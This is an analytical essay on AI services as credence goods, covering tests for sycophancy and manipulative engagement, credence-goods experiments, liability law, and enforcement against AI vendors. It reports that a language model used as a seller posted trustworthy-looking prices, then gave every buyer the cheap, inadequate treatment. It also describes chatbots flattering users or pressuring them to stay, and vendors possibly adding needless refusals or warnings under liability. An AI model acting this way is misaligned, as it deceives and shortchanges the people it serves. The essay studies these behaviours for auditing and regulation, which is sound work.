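The size of the harm is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show that the harm can be severe, but not how often ChatGPT causes it. A month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be partly because people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

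### A test for prolonged use

A tester can check the product's behavior from outside, but the last step needs the vendor's cooperation.

1. Give the service problems with known solutions. Follow a script that asks another question only when something necessary is missing, and count the turns until the problem is solved.
2. Count the offers at the end of answers that the user did not ask for. Have someone who knows the subject mark each as a useful next step, something the answer should have included, or something the user doesn't need.
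3. Say goodbye after four exchanges, in at least 200 separate conversations, and record any reply that pressures the user to stay or hints at withheld information.
4. Ask factual questions neutrally, then again in new conversations where the user states a false answer. Also describe the same dispute from each side and compare the verdicts.
5. Ask the vendor which measurements decided its last few releases, and who could block a release despite good usage figures.

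An offer to draft a letter to the landlord may save the tenant work, but if the service offers to reveal "one exception that could change everything," it is withholding part of the answer, much like the companion app's "one more thing." The tester should run the script once accepting every offer and once declining them all, to see how much the offers lengthen the conversation.

If none of 200 goodbyes gets a manipulative reply, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. For the factual questions, if a model gets 90 out of 100 right when asked neutrally but only 70 when the user suggests a false answer, the suggestion reduced the number of correct answers by 20. This test can miss flattery in personal advice, where a model may flatter users by disagreeing with them. For example, when users say they did wrong, it may assure them that they did what was right for them. It helps to describe the same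 dispute from each side and check whether the model agrees with both, since the tester can do this without knowing who was right. The tester should repeat these checks with the memory feature on, since OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Users of ChatGPT's free plan can turn ads off, so a tester can measure the effect of ads by sending the same questions from accounts with and without them and comparing the turns and offers. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise in unneeded offers from 20% to 25% of answers takes about 1,100 answers per setting. A difference would be evidence that ads affect the answers, provided both accounts use the same model. Finding no difference would not rule out a design that prolongs use, because the vendor could have trained a single model to prolong conversations for everyone.

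A regulator or large customer may be able to obtain a vendor's release records. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. The best evidence that a vendor keeps such a promise would be a version that it refused to release even though the version increased return visits. The records should also show whether the vendor asks users days later if their problem was solved, since a rating given right after an answer mostly measures whether they liked the answer.

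## Experiments on verification and liability

Most of the checks described so far help buyers verify what an AI vendor provided. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model, either verifiability or liability alone is enough to keep sellers honest. When they tested this in a laboratory with Matthias Sutter, liability worked about as well as the model predicts, but verifiability made almost no difference.

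### The 2011 experiment

For *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 936 students played buyers and sellers for money. As in the earlier price examples, a solved problem was worth 10 and the treatments cost 2 and 6. Students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers, keeping the same role throughout. Each round followed the sequence in the model, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

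In the basic version, the computer assigned each buyer one seller per round, and buyers couldn't recognize sellers they had met before. The software enforced the rules, so sellers could not undertreat under liability or overcharge under verifiability. With neither rule, the model predicted no trade.

| Basic version | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
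| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| Seller's average earnings | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |

The undertreatment rate covers buyers with big problems, and the other two fraud rates cover buyers with small ones. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

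Liability nearly doubled trade and raised efficiency from 18% to 84%. Verifiability had no significant effect on either. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out of the market. They were slow to learn that staying out was better. After a treatment that worked, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

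Liability did not stop overcharging, but overcharging cost buyers little because most sellers posted two similar prices. Buyers paid more under liability, an average of 7.77 instead of 7.08, but were still better off because the treatment always worked.

Many sellers were also more honest than the model assumes. When neither rule was in force, 27% of them provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have earned them more whenever a buyer had a big problem.

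### Why verifiability failed

In theory, verifiability works because sellers post equal mark-ups on both treatments, but they did so only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earn the seller 4 and 2 respectively. These prices look fair because an honest seller who charges them splits the gains equally with the buyer, whichever problem the buyer has. But they also reward undertreatment, because the seller earns more on the cheap treatment.

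Equal mark-ups didn't make sellers honest either. Sellers who posted them gave the expensive treatment to 40% of buyers with small problems, although it earned them nothing extra. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore close the gap by giving the expensive treatment, which costs the buyer 4 and the seller nothing.

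Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (2017), tested whether sellers really differ in this way. They ran new markets with 128 students, half of them sellers, and let the computer set the prices. The expensive treatment always cost 8, while the price of the cheap one varied. At a price of 4, a seller could help or hurt the buyer for free, and the choice revealed the seller's attitude:

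- A seller who wants the largest total gain always provides the right treatment.
- A seller who dislikes inequality always provides the expensive one.
- A spiteful seller always provides the wrong one.

When the price of the cheap treatment was higher, treating a big problem properly cost the seller between 1 and 3. Sellers' choices at these prices showed which of them would give up money to treat the problem properly.

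Fewer than a quarter of the sellers behaved as the 2006 model assumes, putting their own earnings first and the buyer's interest second. A large majority behaved as if they either valued efficiency or disliked inequality, and a minority were spiteful.

This mixture can explain the results under all three rules. Without a rule, the model predicts the worst possible treatment, so kind sellers improve on that prediction. Under verifiability with equal mark-ups, it predicts the best possible treatment, so envious and spiteful sellers can only make treatment worse. Under liability, sellers can't undertreat, and even a spiteful seller has no reason to overtreat, because it costs the seller 4 and doesn't hurt a buyer who pays the higher price anyway.

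The 2011 paper offers two further explanations, both about buyers. Of the three frauds, only undertreatment left buyers with an actual loss, and it was the only one they could detect. Buyers who hate losses, or hate being cheated, would therefore stay away unless liability ruled out undertreatment.

AI companies have little reason to envy a customer who earns more than they do, so verifiability might work better with them than it did with students. But everyone in the laboratory knew what each treatment cost the seller, and AI customers don't know this. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2016 model by Hilger in which buyers don't know sellers' costs. Full honesty then breaks down even among purely selfish sellers, because a seller with one set of costs can profit by copying the prices of an honest seller with another. AI customers therefore can't tell from a company's prices whether it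 earns the same mark-up on each service.

### Competition and reputation

In other versions of the 2011 experiment, buyers could choose among all four sellers, recognize sellers they had dealt with before, or both. The table shows efficiency in all 16 conditions.

| Market | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, anonymous | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
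| Assigned seller, recognizable | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Choice of sellers, anonymous | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Choice of sellers, recognizable | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Competition lowered the average price by about 2 and increased trade under every rule, but it did not make sellers honest. With neither rule, buyers got worse service under competition, and anonymous sellers undertreated 73% of those with big problems. With liability, competition benefited buyers so much that sellers earned less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out.

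Verifiability worked better when buyers could choose among sellers. Efficiency reached 34%, or 46% if buyers could also recognize sellers, compared with 13% and 14% with neither verifiability nor liability. Customers of AI services can usually choose among vendors, so these results are more relevant to them than those from the basic version. They suggest that checking token counts and model identity helps in a competitive market, though much less than a guarantee that the work will succeed.

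Reputation alone mainly helped sellers. When neither verification nor liability applied and buyers could recognize their assigned seller, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but the undertreatment rate stayed about the same. Buyers seem to have trusted sellers more but gained little from it. They knew only their own history with each seller, as most customers of a garage do.

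Price competition can weaken the effect of reputation, because low prices leave a seller less to gain from a returning customer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a later experiment in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more often when they competed on price than when prices were fixed.

### Language models as sellers

Erlei put a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), into the same market. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round. Erlei compared four kinds of market: AI buyers with AI sellers, humans with humans, human buyers with AI sellers, and human buyers with human sellers who could delegate their decisions to the AI.

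When AI played both buyer and seller, Erlei either told the sellers to maximize their own payoff, be fair, or maximize the total payoff, or gave them no objective. Erlei ran each combination of rule and objective 40 times. Every AI buyer approached a seller when there was liability, but without it none did, whatever the seller's objective and whether or not the treatment was verifiable.

The buyers' distrust was often justified. Without a rule, sellers told to maximize their own payoff posted prices of 5 and 8, always provided the cheap treatment and charged 8. Sellers with no stated objective also tended to cheat. But the buyers also refused good offers. Under verifiability, sellers told to maximize the total payoff posted prices of 4 and 8, with the same mark-up on both treatments, and would have treated everyone correctly. Buyers would have gained 4 on average by accepting, but they couldn't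 see the seller's objective, so they refused and took the 1.6 instead.

Human markets worked better without liability. About two-thirds of human buyers approached a human seller when there was no rule or a verifiability rule, and just under 80% did under a liability rule. Only 15% to 20% of sellers overcharged, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four potential customers.

These human sellers were far more honest than the students in 2011, perhaps because they played only one round. In the earlier experiment, undertreatment and overcharging became more common as sellers gained experience. The AI may therefore look worse against these sellers than it would against people in a market who had time to learn how to cheat.

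In the markets with human buyers and AI sellers, Erlei told the model to care only about its owner's payoff. One version received only instructions. The other two also received 300 records of earlier trading decisions, with one version getting records from the AI markets and the other from the human markets.

| Rule | Prices, instructions only | Prices, with AI records | Prices, with human records | What all three versions did |
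|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 and 5 | 4 and 7 | 3 and 7 | Cheap treatment, higher price |
| Verifiability | 4 and 7 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 8 | Cheap treatment |
| Liability | 4 and 8 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 8 | Right treatment, higher price |

The seller with human records is the most worrying case. Under verifiability, it learned to charge 4 and 8, prices that signal honesty because the seller earns 2 from either treatment. Buyers trusted it as much as they trusted human sellers, and 67% approached it. It then gave them all the cheap treatment, which left every big problem unsolved. Its customers gained 1 on average, less than they would have received for staying out. Honest treatment would have given them 4 without reducing the seller's profit.

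The model had learned from human sellers which prices attract customers, but not the honesty that made those prices trustworthy. The equal mark-up test described earlier relies on sellers not cheating when they have nothing to gain from it. Some students cheated anyway out of envy, and this model did so for no apparent reason, so a buyer still needs to test a vendor's work even after finding that its prices are neutral.

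Erlei measures efficiency as total income divided by the highest possible income, so a market where nobody trades still scores 27%. Without a rule, markets with AI sellers reached 37% to 38%, compared with 61% for those with human sellers. Under verifiability, they reached 39% to 43%, compared with 65%. Under liability, the two were nearly equal, at 83% to 84% for AI sellers and 84% for humans.

Liability protected the quality of the treatment but not the price. Two of the three AI versions charged 8 for everything, which left buyers with less and sellers with more than in the human market. The version with AI records charged 6, and its buyers did better than those who dealt with humans.

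### Disclosing the seller's objective

In the last kind of market, a large majority of human sellers delegated their decisions to the AI. More of them did so when they could choose its objective. Sellers most often chose to maximize their own payoff or the total payoff, and about 20% chose fairness. Only some buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen.

| Rule | Buyers who traded, objective hidden | Buyers who traded, objective disclosed | Efficiency, hidden | Efficiency, disclosed |
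|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 80% | 52% | 74% |
| Verifiability | 68% | 83% | 52% | 72% |
| Liability | 76% | 87% | 83% | 94% |

The efficiency gains were statistically significant only without liability. Disclosure worked by changing which sellers buyers chose. With neither rule in force, it cut the share of buyers choosing a self-interested AI from 53% to 11% and raised the share choosing one that maximized the total payoff from 20% to 58%.

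Disclosure can also drive customers away. Without a rule, telling buyers that every AI seller was self-interested reduced trade from 70% to 56%. This protected buyers, since the AI would have cheated them, but it also shows why a vendor might prefer not to disclose. Without a rule, sellers earned an average of 1.9 when their AI was self-interested and buyers didn't know it, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it.

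These gains depend on truthful disclosure, which the experiment guaranteed. The sellers also chose their objectives without knowing that buyers might see them. In a real market, a self-interested vendor could announce that its AI puts customers first, and Erlei expects buyers to treat such claims as cheap talk unless regulation backs them. Unenforced promises can still influence people. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an experiment in which sellers who had made a non-binding promise cheated less, apparently to avoid guilt. A company's software may not react the same way.

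### Limits of the AI evidence

Erlei tested one model, which was two years old by late 2026. He left out OpenAI's GPT-4o and several Llama models because they had trouble following the game. Current models can follow far more complicated instructions, but that doesn't show whether they would sell more honestly or cheat more skillfully.

The number of simulations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI buyers all made the same choice under a given rule, and the self-interested sellers that faced human buyers never varied their treatment. The 1,280 refusals by AI buyers without liability are therefore closer to one repeated decision than to 1,280 independent ones. Changing the model or rewording the prompt would test the result better than repeating the same simulation, especially because Erlei notes that wording can affect the prices.

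The prompts may have encouraged cheating. They told the seller that it would never meet the buyer again and, where liability did not apply, that it had no legal duty to solve the problem. They also called the participants "Player A" and "Player B", and a model that would exploit Player B in a game might treat a tenant asking about a lease differently. In commercial products, the model's behavior also depends on its training and the company's instructions, which a single sentence about objectives can't represent.

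Players in a single-round market have no reason to protect a reputation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) extends the same market to repeated rounds, which makes it more like the 2011 experiment and the situation of a vendor with regular customers. Erlei has published his prompts and code, so a company that plans to let an AI agent quote prices and choose services can test its own model before doing so.

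### From laboratory rules to real ones

The most useful result for a rule-maker is that liability outperformed verifiability with students, online participants and a language model. An itemized bill can prevent overcharging, but it doesn't show that the customer received enough service. The 2011 paper concluded that asking the mechanic for the replaced part, as two of its authors had advised in 2006, could not be an effective remedy.

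Requiring vendors to disclose an AI seller's objective is a possible second choice where liability is impractical. Someone would have to check the disclosures, for example by comparing the stated objective with the company's instructions to the model and with the model's behavior in undercover tests.

Liability is more effective in the laboratory than in real markets, because the software made undertreatment impossible. A court can act only afterwards, and only on what the customer can prove. A patient may still be in pain but unable to prove it. Some treatments fail by chance, and a repaired car can break down again for an unrelated reason or because the owner neglected it. A seller liable for every failure would also have to pay for bad luck and customers' carelessness.

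The experiments found little overtreatment under liability, but the sellers in them always knew what was wrong. A seller who is liable for failure and unsure of the problem has a reason to provide the expensive treatment just in case. An AI vendor that had to guarantee its answers might therefore use more reasoning than most questions need, charge more, or refuse difficult questions.

The experiment's numbers also show how much deterrence depends on enforcement. A seller saves 4 by undertreating a big problem. If the only penalty is refunding a price of 8, cheating is profitable unless at least half of the cheated buyers get refunds. If competition lowers the price to 5, the refund is a weaker deterrent, and at least four in five must get one. The tenant may never learn that the answer about the lease was wrong, and so is unlikely to ask for a refund.

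## Verification and liability in practice

### Estimates and old parts

Some American states make keeping the old part a legal right. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 9884.10*, a garage must return replaced parts if the customer asks for them when ordering the work. If the garage must return a part to the manufacturer under a warranty, it must offer to show it to the customer first. California's *Business and Professions Code § 9884.9* requires a written estimate for labor and parts, and the garage can't start work or charge anything until the customer agrees. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Auto repair facilities customer rights* lists similar rights there, with an estimate generally required for repairs above $100.

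Most customers can't tell from an estimate or an old part whether the repair was necessary, and the estimate comes from the garage that hopes to do the work. The existence of these laws isn't evidence that they reduce fraud, and the laboratory results suggest that such rules do little by themselves.

An AI vendor could offer both protections. It could quote a maximum charge before a long agent run and ask for approval before exceeding it. The hidden reasoning is the closest equivalent to the old part, and the audits described earlier resemble California's warranty exception, which only requires the garage to show the part.

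### Trip records on Uber

The evidence for trip records is stronger. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) compared taxis in New York with UberX, Uber's standard service. Uber passengers can follow the route on a phone, rate the driver and complain through the app. In the first half of 2016, they rated 73.5% of trips. Uber adjusted the fare on 1 trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while taxi passengers filed a complaint about 1 trip in 6,356.

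Because the researchers didn't know the best route at the moment of each trip, they paired taxi and Uber trips that ran between the same two places, on the same streets and in the same direction, and started within 15 minutes of each other. This gave them 90,431 pairs.

| Type of trip | Average length | Taxi fare | Extra distance by taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within central Manhattan | 1.7 miles | Metered | None |
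| Metered airport trips, mostly LaGuardia | 10.1 miles | Metered | 8% |
| Between Manhattan and JFK airport | 18.7 miles | Flat, $52 | None |

An 8% detour on an average metered airport trip cost the passenger about $2 at the taxi rate of $2.50 per mile. Detours were longer for passengers from outside New York. Uber's fares also rose with distance, so its drivers had a similar incentive to take detours.

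Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations. Taxis didn't take longer routes to JFK, as they should have if Uber drivers took shorter routes only because they used GPS navigation. Taxi drivers weren't taking longer routes to save time, either. Between Midtown and LaGuardia, they often chose the bridge that made the trip longest, and those trips took more time on average than shorter routes. Taxi drivers who switched to Uber began taking more direct routes, which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to Uber attracting more honest drivers. One of the three researchers worked for Uber, which supplied half of the data, though the taxi records were public.

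The study can't separate the effects of the visible route, the ratings and the refunds. Together they do more than an itemized bill, because the passenger sees both the route the GPS recommends and the one the driver takes. An AI bill lists tokens without indicating how many the task needed. The AI vendor also keeps the record of its own work, whereas Uber keeps a record of what its drivers do. Uber takes a commission of 20% to 30% on each fare, so it isn't entirely neutral, but it still gave refunds.

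### Malpractice and deterrence

The best evidence on liability comes from medicine. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings on American malpractice law. To win, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below professional standards, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. Patients have sued 31% of American physicians at some point, though more than 70% of these cases ended without a payment.

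To test whether the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, researchers look for places where the threat has weakened. Many states have capped the damages a jury can award for pain and suffering. If liability deters negligence, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states adopted caps on medical-malpractice damages. They studied five states that adopted caps, according to Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. The increase was in non-fatal events, and they found no detectable change in deaths after hospitalization.

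The 2026 review nevertheless concludes that caps generally don't harm patients, which seems a little generous. Outside obstetrics, its better-designed studies include one that found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, as well as the increase in adverse events. Two others found fewer accidental deaths, and several found no effect, which can also mean a study was too imprecise to detect one. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps.

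The legal standard may matter more than the size of the payment. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) studied both using hospital records from 1979 to 2005. According to the review's summary of the later published version, raising the standard reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but had no detectable effect where care was already good.

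### Defensive medicine

Liability can also cause overtreatment. Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order unnecessary tests or treatments so that they can't later be accused of missing something. They can also practice a "negative" form, avoiding risky procedures or patients.

The clearest estimate of how liability affects health spending comes from the American military. Active-duty personnel can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals but can sue over care in civilian ones, while their family members can sue over either. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, and those on active duty gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these changes to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence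 suggestive.

Other results are less consistent. Studies disagree about whether weaker liability reduces unnecessary testing, the most familiar example of defensive medicine. In obstetrics, the 2026 review lists ten findings that reforms reduced intensive procedures, ten that they increased them, and 30 of no detectable effect. Frakes and Gruber found in a later study that military immunity increased caesareans. Two studies found that damage caps raised spending in one part of Medicare. One suggested explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits are more willing to try treatments with uncertain benefits, and these may cost more.

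Defensive medicine is probably real but modest. The 5% estimate is for removing liability altogether, so most partial reforms should have a smaller effect. Doctors' pay may also contribute to excess testing, because a doctor paid for each test would still have a financial reason to order it if lawsuits were abolished.

### Contracts and European law

AI customers usually have less protection than patients because of the contract they accept. Under its US terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI offered its services "as is", did not promise accuracy, and told users not to treat answers as their only source of truth. It capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, and required individual arbitration for most disputes. Vendors often revise their terms, so a buyer needs to read the current ones.

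European law will soon give some users a claim that doesn't depend on the contract. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, explains that all 27 member states must adopt it by December 9, 2026. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, a day earlier than the original text stated, and the old rules still cover older products.

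The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, lost or corrupted data and, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, property damage of any amount. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination, and it excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Under the directive, information is not itself a product, so lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot's false statement is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

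People with other losses can still bring claims under national law, because the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves open claims based on a contract, a warranty or the vendor's fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a vendor's fault caused its AI's output, and could have ordered vendors of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

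### Enforcement over accuracy claims

A regulator can act without proving that any particular answer was wrong, if the vendor misled customers about how good its answers are. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures. To support that rate at the usual 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

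The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has brought similar cases. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on ordinary text in independent testing. DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

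Both companies sold credence goods. A customer who could tell whether a machine wrote an essay, for example, wouldn't need a detector. But both companies were small and had made specific claims, and a vendor can reduce the risk of a similar case by publishing no accuracy figures. Action against false figures therefore works best alongside a requirement to publish accurate ones.

The largest vendors are now under investigation too. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. A spokesperson confirmed that they concern possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Twelve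 days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC's powers cover how companies charge, so it could investigate padded answers or false token counts. The reported demands focus on safety, though the marketing documents may contain claims about accuracy. An earlier demand, sent to OpenAI in 2023, addressed accuracy more directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency asked for every public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products and any research on how well consumers understood them. That research would help show whether a company knew that its customers trusted it too much.

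States have also sued OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). A court may reject these allegations.

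### A wrong answer about tax

Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it whether a $10,000 grant is taxable. The chatbot says it definitely isn't. She leaves the grant off her tax return, and the tax office later demands $2,500 in tax and a $500 penalty. She owed the $2,500 anyway, so the answer cost her only the $500 and any interest, though she also had to spend time correcting the return.

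| Route | What she would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor broke a promise about its answers | The terms promise no accuracy, and a cap like OpenAI's would limit her to $240 |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, causation and a loss | It is unclear what duty a chatbot's maker owes her, and many courts restrict claims for purely financial losses |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused a covered kind of harm | A tax penalty is a purely financial loss |
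| Consumer protection | The vendor misled customers about its product, usually in a way that cost her money | She needs a misleading claim by the vendor, beyond the wrong answer itself |

Some of these obstacles are weaker in some places. European consumer law, for example, can void unfair limits on liability.

In a negligence case, the vendor would probably reply that she should have checked the answer. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe how American states treat shared fault in malpractice cases, and similar rules apply to negligence generally. If a court found her 40% at fault, she would recover $300 in most states, but nothing in states such as Alabama, where any fault can defeat the claim.

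Proving a breach would take more than one conversation, because the vendor can call a single wrong answer bad luck. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer in 18 of 20 new conversations, the error is systematic. Stronger evidence would be an internal test in which the model stated 95% confidence on tax questions but was right 75% of the time, especially if the vendor then released the model without a warning. A customer would need a court order to get the test results, and few people would go to court over $500. A regulator could request the results on behalf of every customer.

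If the same chatbot had injured someone in the EU by recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, the claim would be stronger. The injured person would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but Reed Smith notes that a court can order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. The court can also presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The company could still argue that bad information isn't a defect.

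### Would liability make AI defensive?

An AI company that feared lawsuits could respond as doctors do, by using more reasoning or refusing risky questions. It could also add warnings. At $40 per million tokens, a 50-word warning (about 67 tokens) costs the customer 0.27 cents and the company even less.

The vendor's most likely response to liability depends on pricing. Under per-token pricing, both liability and billing give the vendor a reason to produce longer answers. Under a flat subscription, protecting itself with a refusal costs the vendor less than extra reasoning, so subscribers are more likely to get warnings and refusals than more careful work.

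AI vendors have shown little sign of defensive behavior so far. Medical disclaimers became less common between 2022 and 2025, when fear of lawsuits should have made them more common. Guessing rates also differ widely among vendors that sell in the same countries, which suggests that the law isn't the main influence on when a model declines to answer. But these vendors have faced little liability for wrong answers, so their behavior is a poor guide to what they would do under a stricter rule.

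The 5% estimate from military hospitals can't be applied to AI services either, because one AI company's policy affects all its customers. The company can also test on thousands of questions whether its caution helps, which is hard for a doctor to do. Liability would improve the service if it led the company to put warnings mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

An auditor could use the new European rules to measure the effect in much the same way as the military study. The auditor would send the same health and tax questions from accounts in the EU and the United States, before and after a vendor releases its first model under the directive, and record warnings, refusals, tokens and accuracy. If warnings on health questions rose from 10% to 25% of answers in the EU and from 10% to 15% in the United States, the extra 10 percentage points in the EU would suggest a defensive response.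 The evidence would be stronger if tax answers, where the directive doesn't cover the likely harm, showed no such gap. If accuracy and calibration didn't improve, the extra warnings would probably be unnecessary, like scans ordered in defensive medicine.

This comparison would miss a vendor that changes its model everywhere at once, because American and European users would then get the same warnings. In that case, the difference between health and tax questions would be better evidence.

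## Choosing a pricing contract

A buyer who can't count on the courts can still choose how to pay. The best evidence on how payment methods affect sellers' behavior comes from medicine, where insurers have tried many ways of paying doctors and economists have reproduced the main ones in laboratory experiments.

### Fees per service and fixed fees per patient

In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) had 42 medical students play physicians. Each student chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients, after seeing how much every choice would earn them and help the patient. The researchers gave the money value of the patients' benefits to a charity that treats cataracts, so worse treatment meant less money for real patients. Twenty students earned a fee for each service. The other 22 received a fixed payment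 per patient and kept whatever they didn't spend on services.

The best quantity averaged 5 services. Students paid per service provided 6.6, and students on a fixed payment provided 4.4.

| Patient's health | Best quantity | Provided, fee per service | Provided, fixed payment | Benefit lost, fee per service | Benefit lost, fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
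| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Averaged over all patients, the two systems look almost equally good, with losses of 10% and 13%. But healthy patients did significantly better under the fixed payment. Sicker patients seemed to do better under fees, though that difference was not statistically significant. If AI services follow the same pattern, a flat price suits a company whose requests are mostly routine, and metered pricing suits one whose requests are mostly hard.

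The students maximized their own profit in only 8% of their choices. In *Using artefactual field and lab experiments to investigate how fee-for-service and capitation*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that practicing doctors, medical students and other students all provided more services under fees than under fixed payments, though the size of the difference varied by group. According to *Looking inside the lab*, a review of such experiments, medical students provided fewer services under fees than other students did.

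The wording of the task can also matter. In *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, students paid per service gave one type of patient 2.11 services too many under neutral instructions and 0.96 too many under instructions that described a medical setting. Doctors always gave these patients the right number.

Green (2014), in *Payment systems in the healthcare industry*, compared fees, fixed payments, salaries and pay for performance in an experiment where participants did real work. She found that participants already wanted to provide good care, and that relying only on financial incentives lowered quality and raised costs. In her 2011 conference summary, *Payment Structures in the Medical Community*, salaries produced the best service. A salary resembles an equal mark-up because the doctor earns the same whatever she provides, so her choice of treatment is left to her conscience.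 An AI vendor's software may have nothing comparable to a conscience. The model in Erlei's experiment charged equal mark-ups and still gave everyone the cheap treatment.

### Medicare and Sears

The same trade-off appears outside the laboratory. Until 1983, Medicare largely reimbursed hospitals for their treatment costs. It then began paying a fixed price per admission, based on the diagnosis, so hospitals kept the difference if they spent less. Researchers at the RAND research institute compared about 14,000 Medicare patients from before and after the change, all with one of five serious conditions. In 1990, they reported that hospital stays had become 24% shorter, but that among patients sent home, the share in unstable condition had risen from 10% to 15%.

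Adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, 30-day mortality was 16.5% before the change and 15.4% after it. Much of the hospital time before the change therefore seems to have done little for survival, although medicine also improved between the two periods and the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old system. Under the new prices, hospitals could also earn more by recording a more serious diagnosis than the patient had, which is a form of overcharging.

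Sears, the American department store chain, changed its staff's pay instead of its customers' prices. Its car repair centers paid service advisers partly by commission and set sales quotas for certain repairs. In June 1992, California regulators accused the centers of selling unnecessary repairs on 34 of 38 undercover visits. Sears denied any deliberate fraud but dropped the commissions and quotas that month. The visits all came before the change, so they don't show how much it helped. The case gives AI buyers a reason to ask whether the vendor's account managers earn a bonus when a customer uses more tokens, since that would make their advice on effort levels less reliable.

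### Contracts on sale in 2026

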